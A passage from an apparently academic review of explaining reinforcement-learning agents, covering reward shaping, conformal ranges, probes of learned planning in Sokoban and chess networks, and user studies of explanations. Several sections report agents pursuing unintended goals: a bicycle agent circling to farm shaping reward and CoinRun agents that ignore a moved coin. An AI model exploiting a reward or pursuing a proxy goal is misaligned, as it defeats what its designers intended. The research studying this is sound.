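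The calculation requires exact transition probabilities, which are known for few real systems. Its size is less of a problem, because Gross considers only the states that the policy can reach. The shortage calculation covered 5,209 states out of nearly 1.7 million. Checking the full model showed that the best possible policy would have a shortage probability of about 3 in 10 billion, so the trained agent was far from the safest possible.

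Even an event defined over several steps can hold trivially. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes a grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. If it visits a square marked "act", it must later visit one marked "reset". One successful path visits both squares, while another, equally long, avoids "act". Both satisfy the rule with probability 1, but on the second path the agent never has to visit "reset".

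Bacchiani tests a path by asking whether it would still satisfy the rule if resetting were impossible. In this case, an outcome sequence for each square would also reveal the difference, because it would show visits to "act" and "reset" on one path and none on the other. Step-by-step predictions and multi-step events can therefore each provide information that the other lacks.

### The same policy with different rewards

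Shaping rewards, such as those in Lunar Lander, make learning easier but can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites an early experiment in which an agent was rewarded for cycling towards a goal but not penalised for cycling away. The agent rode in circles, collecting the reward on each lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following reward to each step from s to s′:

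$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

By the theorem, the added reward does not change the optimal policies. Any other form of added reward changes the optimal policy in at least some environments. If an episode ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.

Suppose that a task takes three steps, with γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 4, 7 and 0:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
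| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Potential before → after | 0 → 4 | 4 → 7 | 7 → 0 | |
| Added reward | 4 | 3 | −7 | 0 |
| New reward | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The agent does the same thing in both versions. A user given an explanation based on the original reward would think that everything depends on the last step, while a user given one based on the new reward would see steady progress.

To see what happens in general, add up the shaping rewards along a run. The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, once added and once subtracted, so only the potential of the starting state remains:

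$$\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Therefore, for any fixed policy,

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where Q′ is the action value with shaping. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the differences between them survive. This includes the gaps that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select important states. The level of a value does not survive. As Klassen notes, setting each potential to the state's optimal value would make every optimal state value zero.

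The expected reward at each step changes by γ times the expected potential after the step, minus the expected potential before it. If D_h is the running difference in reward between actions a₁ and a₂ up to step h, shaping turns it into

$$D'_h = D_h + \gamma^{h+1}\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_{h+1}) \mid a_1] - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_{h+1}) \mid a_2]\big)$$

The extra term vanishes in the long run, so the final gap stays the same, but the gap at earlier steps may be completely different. For example, suppose the drone chooses between four coins and a treasure chest, without discounting. If the potentials on the upper path are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, the rewards for going up change from 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 to 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. These are the same rewards as for the four coins, so the running difference is zero at every step.

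Reward shaping doesn't change event probabilities, because it changes neither the policy being explained nor the environment. The drone, for example, is just as likely to open a chest at step 4. This is a good reason to explain what will happen in terms of events and to use rewards mainly to show how the agent weighs them.

The theorem also gives a check on reward decomposition. If shaping has the required form, its component is worth −Φ(s) for every action, so it can't be a reason to prefer one action over another. If the component differs between actions, either the shaping has a different form or the agent's values contain an error.

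Ng and colleagues studied training, so these consequences for explanations are inferences from their theorem. Jenner and Gleave (2022) provide the closest evidence in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, though they studied reward functions rather than predictions of future rewards. On a small grid, a reward of 1 at the goal was easy to understand, but shaping made it much harder. They therefore searched for potentials that would simplify a reward function without changing the optimal policy.

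One measure of complexity averages log(1 + |r|) over the rewards r. Summed over the three steps above, this gives 2.4 for the rewards 0, 0, 10 and 4.4 for 4, 3, 3, so the single large reward counts as simpler. The search recovered nearly the original reward on the grid. It was less successful with rewards learned from human-style feedback, which remained noisy. A designer could simplify a reward this way before explaining a policy, but the result would still be one of many equivalent ways to write the reward.

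Shaping is still in use, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lets the potentials change throughout training while preserving the guarantee. Two versions of the same agent could then have different reward sequences just because the potentials changed between them.

Other methods deliberately move rewards in time. *RUDDER* (2018) addresses tasks in which the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes how RUDDER trains a network to predict an episode's total reward, then divides the prediction among the steps. In the Atari game Venture, the player scores only by picking up a treasure, but RUDDER moves some of the reward to the moment the player enters the treasure's room. In Bowling, it rewards the actions that steer the ball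 towards the pins.

A chart of these redistributed rewards would show when the agent does something that makes success more likely, while a chart of the original rewards would show when the points arrive. Both could be useful, but a user who mistook the first for the second would expect the treasure too early. Another method covered in the 2023 paper divides the total equally among all steps, which would turn 0, 0, 10 into three rewards of 3.33 and remove the timing.

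### Outcomes that nobody chose to track

Suppose a taxi can take either of two equally long routes, one of which passes a school at closing time. Ruggeri and colleagues track six events for their taxi: moving, getting stuck in traffic, refuelling, picking up the passenger, dropping them off and failing. All six could have the same probabilities on both routes. The action values would be equal too, because the reward doesn't depend on the school. A general value function would show the difference only if somebody had defined one for schools.

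In the taxi experiment, the six events cover everything that can happen while the trip lasts, so any probability left over at a step should be the chance that the trip has ended. Ruggeri and colleagues label it "terminated/unknown" because it also includes any probability missing from the other events through the explainers' errors. The school would not show up in this remainder, since driving past it counts as an ordinary move.

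Recording all future states lets a user decide later which outcome to ask about. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes the successor measure, which, like a belief map, records where an agent is expected to go without reference to any reward. If the taxi's state includes its street, a parent could ask about the school after training. But someone still has to ask, and the record omits anything the state leaves out, such as noise or a passenger's discomfort.

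Some methods look for notable behaviour in recorded runs instead. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) study simulated robots with two objectives, such as moving fast and saving energy. Their program cuts the runs into overlapping segments of 20 steps and groups similar ones. For each group, it then trains a copy of the agent without those segments and measures how the results change for each objective. This could show, for example, that long leaps increase speed but use more energy.

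Nobody has to name the leaps beforehand, but a person has to recognise what the segments in a group have in common. The scores also measure effects only on the objectives the designer supplied. If floor damage were not one of those objectives, the scores would not include any damage from the robot's leaps, although someone watching the segments might notice it.

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) starts with policies that someone has already sorted into desirable and undesirable ones, and searches for a logical formula that distinguishes the two groups, such as one about the order of two events. The formula can reveal a combination of events that the user hadn't considered, but it can only use conditions that the model already labels, so it can't mention the school if the model has no label for it.

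### What an interval adds

An explanation could also give a range around each prediction. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest doing this with *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of the range from the predictor's errors on data it was not trained on. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) develops such a method for the total discounted reward.

The method first trains a model of the return on part of the data. It then compares the model's predictions with returns calculated from the rest of the data. Each of these returns combines several observed rewards with a sample from the model for everything later. If 90% of the differences are at most 3 points, a predicted return of 12 gets a range of 9 to 15. The method also corrects for dependence between neighbouring data points and for data gathered by another policy.

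Gan and colleagues point out that a learned distribution of returns may be wrong, so a range taken directly from it and meant to contain 90% of returns may contain far fewer. In their experiments, which included a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the conformal ranges were more reliable.

The guarantee applies on average over the states where someone uses the method. The ranges could be right only 45% of the time for a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and 95% of the time for the rest, and still be right 90% of the time overall. Gan and colleagues raise a similar concern about average returns, which can make a treatment policy look beneficial while it harms some patients.

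The chance that at least one range is wrong grows with the length of the sequence. If each of 30 entries has a 95% range and the errors are independent, that chance is 79%. Ranges of about 99.8% would keep it below 5%, but they would be wider.

For an event such as an overflow, a range for the probability is more useful than a range for the outcome. The overflow either happens or doesn't, so if its probability is 50%, a 90% range for the outcome has to include both 0 and 1, and an operator learns nothing from it. A range for the probability, say 40% to 60%, shows how uncertain the explainer's estimate is at that step, but the drone's two charging policies could still have identical ranges at both steps.

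## Does the sequence give the agent's reasons, or only the consequences of its actions?

Suppose someone removes the coins from the drone's lower path and the drone goes down anyway. It will collect nothing, so the correct outcome sequence is five zeros. The drone's own value for going down, learned while the coins were there, is still 3.52. The move could also have a different cause, since the network might respond to the colour of the lower path and send the drone that way wherever the coins were.

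An explanation can describe what will happen under the policy, what the agent's own predictor predicts, or what inside the agent produces the choice. The first two should be similar for a well-trained agent in familiar surroundings, but an explanation that is correct about one of the three can still be wrong about another.

### What each method describes

The separate explainer of Ruggeri and colleagues describes the consequences of the agent's actions, as do rollouts. The agent does not use the explainer to select actions, and the explainer would work equally well for a policy that followed a fixed list of moves and predicted nothing. A description of consequences is enough for an operator who wants to know whether a tank will overflow. Treating the consequences as the agent's reasons requires assuming that the agent chose the action because of them.

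Belief maps come closer to showing what the agent expects, because they record the visits from which it learned its values during training. But they don't describe how the agent chooses, since it acts on those values without using the map. Yau and colleagues state that they do not try to understand the internal computations behind a value.

The agents of Towers and colleagues choose an action by the sum of its predicted rewards, regardless of how that sum is split over time. The drone would still go down if its list for that action were 3.52, 0, 0, 0, 0 instead of 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81. The coins' earlier arrival helps explain why it goes down, because discounting during training made them worth more than the chest, but the drone doesn't compare arrival times when it chooses.

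Reward decomposition has the same limitation, since moving a point from coins to chests would not change the choice either. The split can affect the choice in Lin and colleagues' agents, because the function that combines the predicted features can give one feature more or less weight depending on the others.

Agents trained with PPO choose actions using a policy, called the *actor*, and not the separate value function, called the *critic*. Deleting the critic after training would not change how the agent acts. The critic's values may still help to explain how the policy developed.

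An agent's actor and critic networks can learn different goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a particular location, so an explanation based on the critic would have given the wrong goal for the actor.

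| Method | What it describes | Does the agent use it to choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts and separate explainers | What will happen | No |
| Belief maps | What the agent's values assume | No |
| Lists of predicted rewards | What the agent expects, by time | Only the sum |
| Reward decomposition | What the agent expects, by type of reward | Only the sum |
| Features with a combining function | What the agent expects, by feature | Yes |
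| Critic of a separate policy | What the critic expects | No |

### When the agent expects the wrong thing

An agent's false expectation can be the most useful thing for a developer to see. Suppose a blackjack player has 12 and the dealer shows a 10. The next card takes the player over 21 only if it counts as ten, which has a probability of 4/13, or 31%. If an agent's stored experience contains five such draws and three went bust, it will learn a risk of 60% and may stop drawing. A forecast showing the correct risk of 31% would not explain why the agent stopped. Showing the learned risk of 60% would explain it, and would suggest giving the agent more experience of drawing on 12.

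Yau and colleagues' badly trained blackjack agent made this kind of error even with a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5. No single card can take a hand of 7 over 21, so the agent presumably overestimated its chance of going bust because of what it expected from later draws.

An agent's expectations can differ from what happens without being mistaken. CartPole has no randomness, so the same start and policy always produce the same run. The agent's belief map still showed much more uncertainty about the future than the simulation did. Yau and colleagues think this is because they had sorted positions and speeds into coarse categories. If poles leaning by 1 degree and by 3 degrees fall into the same category, the agent can't tell them apart, so its expectations have to cover both futures even though the simulation shows only the one that will occur.

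Yau and colleagues list other sources of mismatch. The environment may change after training, especially if it contains other agents whose behaviour changes. The learning method may also be biased. For example, an agent that always takes the highest of several noisy estimates will tend to overestimate future reward.

Comparing the agent's predicted outcomes with a simulation can help locate a fault. If a car predicted a safe trip but crashed, a developer should examine its training data and learning method. If it predicted the crash and still took the action that led to it, the reward function is more likely to be at fault.

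With neural networks, however, what looks like the agent's false expectation may be an error in the map, because the proof that maps and values agree covers only tabular methods. Yau and colleagues warn that attributing the wrong intention to an agent could lead people to make harmful corrections or blame the wrong party for an accident.

### Do agents represent the future internally?

The methods described so far add a predictor to the agent or read one that its designers built in. Other researchers have looked for predictions that a network learned to make on its own. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the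 game. Bush and colleagues count it as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the network's activity at one square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board, and the predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

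A probe can pick up information that the agent doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also altered the activity. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered:

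| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the represented routes influence what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates these routes is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which a route that looked good was replaced by a better one. The decoded plans also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, as one would expect if it kept searching while it waited.

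*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that the plans of a similar Sokoban network can be read without probes. The network stores its memory in 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means that a box or the agent will later move from that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

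Some channels mainly represent moves within the next ten steps, and others represent later moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over. The network therefore records timing, but much more coarsely than an outcome sequence does. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that connections between channels build a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, while obstacles cancel the steps that lead into them. These connections encode how each move changes a position, which makes them part of a learned model of the game.

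The plans in both studies consist of moves, so they resemble belief maps more than lists of expected rewards. Both studies also concern the same type of network, which is designed to repeat its calculations several times before each move, in a game where planning is unusually important.

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied how the network picks moves without the search. It used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not.

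For each puzzle, they replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this in one of the later layers, at the square where the third move (the player's own second) would end, typically reduced the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activity at the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, reduced it only to about 37%. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

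Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and chose puzzles in which looking ahead was likely to matter, so their results may not apply to ordinary positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, though this depends strongly on the position.

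A network may represent the right future and still not act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same chess network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer found the solution but the final output was a different move. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. When they counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

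The network also estimates who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, it gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. An explanation based on those values would have supported the correct move, which the network did not choose.

### An agent that plans with its own model

MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, seems better suited to explanation by its own forecasts, because it simulates future moves in a learned model before it acts. At each simulated position z, it tries the action a with the highest value of

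$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a|z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here Q is the action's estimated value so far, N counts how often the search has tried each action, π is the probability that a learned policy assigns to the action, and c is a weight. When choosing which move to play, the program favours the one its search tried most often. It may therefore pass over a move because the learned policy gave that move a low probability and the search rarely tried it.

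*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards predicted by MuZero's model with real ones in CartPole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. The errors were close to zero for the first steps but grew as the predictions extended to ten steps, or five in Breakout, even for MuZero's own policy. The errors were larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to take. This is a problem for contrastive explanations, because a foil is usually an action that the agent was unlikely to take.

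He and colleagues also let the program search without guidance from the learned policy. Planning with the learned model then worked to some extent in CartPole but failed completely in the other two games. They conclude that the policy normally keeps the search in areas where the model is more accurate.

MuZero's forecasts influence its choices, but they can be wrong, and its learned policy also influences those choices. The forecasts are also hard to show to a user, because the model learns to predict rewards, values and its own policy, but not what the next screen or board will look like.

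### Different goals, same behaviour

An agent's behaviour may also fit more than one goal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse how much one can learn about a reward function from data such as demonstrations. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. For example, multiplying every reward by 10 does not change the best policy, and neither do certain kinds of reward shaping.

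A less obvious change moves reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose a taxi's move succeeds with probability 0.9. The designer could give the taxi 0.9 points whether or not the move succeeds, or 1 point for success and nothing for failure. Only the second option rewards success more than failure, but the expected reward for attempting the move is 0.9 in both cases. The best policy and the expected reward at every step are therefore the same.

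Skalse and colleagues also prove that later calculations can't restore this kind of lost information. Event probabilities are the same for all reward functions that produce the same policy, so they can't reveal the agent's goal. A sequence of expected rewards doesn't reveal it either, because it uses the reward function that the designer supplied. It shows how much of that reward the agent will collect, but the agent could be collecting it as a side effect of pursuing something else.

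Richens and colleagues note that other methods infer an agent's goal from its policy and a model of its environment, whereas theirs infers the model from the policy and the goal. Skalse and colleagues show that even a perfect record of the policy and a perfect model of the environment may leave several goals possible.

The ambiguity is harmless as long as all the possible goals lead to the same behaviour, but they may not in a new situation. CoinRun gives 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level, their agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. On the training levels, an agent whose goal was the coin and one that only ran right could have had identical outcome sequences, reaching the coin at the same step.

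They found similar failures in two maze games:

- One agent learned to find a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.
- Another agent earned points only for opening chests, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

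More varied training can reduce the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels reduced it greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The agent then went to the coin wherever it was in the test levels.

Forecasts for altered situations could help to expose such goals. If the coin were moved, rollouts would show the agent running past it, though an explainer trained only on ordinary levels might wrongly predict that the agent would collect it. If the agent's own predictor still predicted 10 points at the end of the level, that error would be a valuable clue, but it would leave more than one possible goal. Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to determine whether their agent was moving right or heading for the wall at the end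 of the level.

### What should an explanation explain?

Rachum and colleagues separate the *explanation target* (what needs explaining) from the *explanation source* (the information that explains it). An outcome sequence is a source whose usual target is a single action. From three surveys, they counted 192 papers that explain policies, 105 that explain actions, 17 that explain learning, 11 that explain individual runs, and only 3 that try to explain what the agent is optimising.

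They add habits as a further target. For a car that drives too close to others, the number that measures the habit, m(π), could be

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\big[1 - \pi(\text{slower}\,|\,o)\big]$$

where D is a fixed set of situations with another car close ahead. The number is high if the agent rarely slows down. It depends on the agent's choices and not on their consequences, so nobody has to simulate a crash to calculate it. A developer could also estimate how much each piece of recent training data raised or lowered it. The explanation would then come from the agent's past instead of its predicted future.

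In a simulated highway example from Rachum and colleagues, the agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for the additional crashes. An outcome sequence for one decision could show the risk of a crash, but not how the agent learned to take that risk. Measuring the agent's behaviour in specific situations is also difficult, because the situations have to be chosen well. For example, a measure of overtaking based on cars 20 metres ahead would miss a policy that changes lanes at 10 metres.

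Bacchiani raises a related question about why a policy follows a rule that designers used in training. The rule may have shaped the policy, the environment may leave no alternative, or the ordinary reward may already lead to the same behaviour. Weakening the rule, retraining the agent and comparing the two policies may not show which reason is correct, because Bacchiani proves that the same policy can be perfect under both versions of the rule. Any difference between the two policies may then come only from how the agents break ties.

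## Do people understand agents better with these explanations?

In the pilot survey by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people saw pairs of example explanations of the grid-crossing agent and picked the one in each pair that helped them most to understand it. They then said what had guided their choices: length, amount of information, whether the explanation covered a single action or a whole strategy, and whether it described near or distant consequences. They preferred explanations that covered a strategy and gave plenty of information. But they never had to use the explanations, so the survey shows only what they liked, and they might have liked a fluent explanation that misdescribed the agent just as much.

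### What to measure

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object to relying on this kind of evidence. Researchers often call an explanation a success because people rated it highly, without testing it on the task or audience it was meant for. Ratings may also depend on who answers and how the question is worded. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure *actionability*, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change what people do. For people who are debugging an agent, they propose several tests:

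| What people have to do | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Easy to check | Sometimes easy to guess, and reveals little about long tasks |
| Pick the agent's goal from a list | Easy to score | Requires several agents trained on different rewards |
| Predict the agent's next sub-goal | Suits long tasks | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Find a change in the state that would alter the action | Easy to check | The smallest such change is expensive to compute |

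For people who work alongside an agent, one suggestion is to record the team's score and how often the partners get in each other's way, although a team can score well without any explanation.

The test also limits what an explanation may contain. If people have to predict the next action, the explanation can't mention it. This rules out most outcome sequences, because they describe what follows a named action. If people have to guess the agent's goal, the explanation can't name the source of its rewards.

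### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the goal test with 100 people recruited online. They trained four agents to play Ms Pacman, each with a different reward. In this game, the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for a while after eating an energy pill. One agent earned points for dots, one for energy pills and ghosts, and one for every step it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so its best strategy was to get caught quickly.

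Participants saw a screen from the game with an explanation of what one of the agents would do there, and chose its goal from the four. Each participant answered four questions on each of four types of explanation:

- a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation in the past
- a chart of the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps, with a summary written by a language model
- a sentence that gave the agent's next action
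- a saliency map for that action

This produced 1,600 answers, 400 for each type of explanation. Someone who guessed every time would be right on about 25% of them. The table shows the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100, with the overall percentages in the last row:

| Agent's goal | Reward | Videos | Reward summaries | Next action | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
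| Eat dots | 1 every 2 or 3 steps | 41 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 1 every 20 to 30 steps | 69 | 31 | 18 | 21 |
| Survive | 0.5 every step | 58 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Lose a life | −0.5 every step | 45 | 51 | 26 | 16 |
| All goals | | 53.0% | 34.9% | 28.7% | 22.5% |

Participants did best with the two explanations that describe the future, but they did clearly better than guessing for every goal only with the videos. With the videos, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with nine with the reward summaries and about five expected from guessing.

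Most of the summaries' advantage over guessing came from the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. Accuracy for the other three goals together was about 30%. Participants didn't make full use of the sign of the rewards. Someone who used only the sign, and guessed among the other three goals when it was positive, would have correctly answered all the questions about losing a life and a third of the others, for an overall accuracy of 50% compared with the participants' 35%.

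To tell the positive goals apart, participants had to notice the size and timing of the rewards, which is the information an outcome sequence adds. Participants shown the surviving agent chose "eat dots" 42 times and the correct answer only 27 times. These two goals may be hard to separate even for an expert. An agent that earns one point for eating a dot every two or three steps averages between 0.33 and 0.5 per step, so if it is unsure when it will reach each dot, its chart will look much like a steady 0.5.

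The test also put the summaries at a disadvantage because they had to leave out where the rewards came from. Mentioning dots would have revealed the answer. A developer trying to understand a real agent would have no reason to omit this information. The result therefore doesn't show how well people would do with a sequence of named events, such as the taxi's refuelling and pickup.

Towers suggests in the thesis that participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect the charts with the goals. Some of their comments support this. One wrote that they would not feel confident identifying goals from a graph without more experience of that sort of mathematics, although another thought the summaries gave a better view of what the agent was planning. But the 39 participants with some experience of AI answered 33.0% of questions correctly, compared with 36.2% for the other 61. These figures combine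 all four types of explanation, so the participants with AI experience could still have done better than the others on the summaries.

The videos may have done better for reasons other than the information they gave about the future. They also showed the agent moving around the maze, and people could follow them without knowing what an expected reward was. A fairer comparison would present the same future outcomes as a video, a chart and a list of events. The videos still caused some confusion when strategies overlapped. For the agent that ate dots, more people chose "energy pills and ghosts" (46) than the correct answer (41).

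Participants did fairly well on the surviving agent when they knew only its next action, partly because they favoured "survive" whatever the agent was doing. They chose it for 36% of all questions with this explanation. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Participants mistook the agent that was trying to die for the dot-eater 37 times and identified it correctly 16 times. Towers and colleagues think this happens because people and networks rely on different parts of the screen for a goal.

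The participants may not always have been paying attention. They spent an average of over 30 seconds on the first question and about 15 on the last, and the survey had no attention checks after the introductory questions. Accuracy hardly changed, from 31.7% on the first question to 30.7% on the last, as one might expect, since participants were not told whether their answers were right. Towers and colleagues would use clearer instructions and more questions per explanation if they ran the survey again.

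### Do reward bars help?

The best evidence for explanations based on value functions concerns reward decomposition, usually shown as a bar for each type of reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested these bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four objects to attack at each of 14 decision points. Before each attack, participants predicted the target. Afterwards they saw the result, along with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither, depending on their group. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

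The group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. Across all groups, people who saw reward bars scored higher than people who did not (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Participants also learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. This may partly reflect the instructions, which described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. More impressively, eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a fault in the agent, which expected penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved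 differently when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 who mentioned this had seen them.

The results were less encouraging when people predicted the agent's next target. Their success varied greatly between decisions, and there was no evidence that any group improved with practice. People can apparently learn an agent's general preferences without getting much better at predicting what it will do next.

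Septon and colleagues asked participants to compare pairs of rewards, such as high speed and driving in the right-hand lane, and say which one the agent prioritised or whether it favoured neither. After screening, 127 participants remained for a highway driving task and 159 for Pacman. Some saw reward bars next to still images, while others saw short videos without bars. The scenes were either important states selected by HIGHLIGHTS or a random sample of the agent's behaviour.

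Reward bars improved accuracy in both tasks, and the difference was larger in Pacman. HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy only in Pacman. One of the highway agents earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, which are fairly similar rewards. The percentage of participants who identified its preference was:

| | Random scenes | HIGHLIGHTS scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Videos without bars | 18% | 26% |
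| Images with reward bars | 44% | 55% |

Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so the videos alone didn't help here. Videos did best in the Ms Pacman test, but the two tests required different information from the explanations. Reward bars are labelled with the reward types, and participants had to say which type the agent preferred, so in some cases they could nearly read the answer off the chart. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. In the goal test, the reward summaries had no such labels. Comparing the percentages from the two studies therefore doesn't show that splitting a value by source is more helpful than splitting it by time.

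### Showing the road not taken

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) comes closest to comparing the two approaches directly. Its method, COViz, shows what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. Only the first action changes, as in Ruggeri and colleagues' comparisons, but the user sees a video of a single run instead of averages. The video shows the actual car and an alternative car, drawn as a red rectangle, which starts from the same place and moves away over the next seven steps.

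Amitai and colleagues used three highway agents with different preferences for speed, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one type of explanation for all three agents. In the second, 49 participants saw all the types except the plain summary videos, which showed only what the agent did. The average percentages of correct comparisons were:

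| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary videos | 31% | – |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos of both outcomes with reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Reward bars did slightly better than outcome videos in both studies, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064). Combining them worked much better than using either alone. People seem to benefit from seeing both what the agent expects to gain and what its actions lead to. The improvement was largest for an agent whose two main preferences were easy to confuse, because driving in the right-hand lane often went together with changing lanes.

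Part of the improvement may come from the extra reward bars rather than the video. People who saw only reward bars got them for the chosen action, while people who saw the combination got bars for both actions. Testing this would require a group that saw both sets of bars and no video. Practice may also have helped in the second study, which always showed the combination last, but it can't explain the similar result in the first study.

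It is also unclear how much better than guessing participants did with the separate explanations. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random, but in their example question participants choose which of two rewards the agent prefers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. If participants could also answer that the agent had no preference, as in Septon and colleagues' studies, guessing would be right 33% of the time and the description would make sense.

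The choice of scenes mattered too. Amitai and colleagues first picked states with a large gap in action values, but the agent then had a strong incentive to return to its original path after the forced action, so the two videos looked almost identical. They instead picked states from which the two runs reached states with very different values after seven steps. This makes the videos more likely to differ, but an operator may ask about a decision where little differs after seven steps. When the researchers sampled scenes at random, some were uninformative, and for these only the combination did better than chance.

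### A comparison with plain values

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) included plain values among the explanations they tested in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Their own method trains extra networks, called *influence predictors*, alongside the agent. Each one learns how strongly one source of reward affects each state. When a user proposes a different action, a simulator produces the agent's path and the alternative, and the predictors show which source matters more on each path. A template turns this into a sentence, for example that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles and that going up feels safer.

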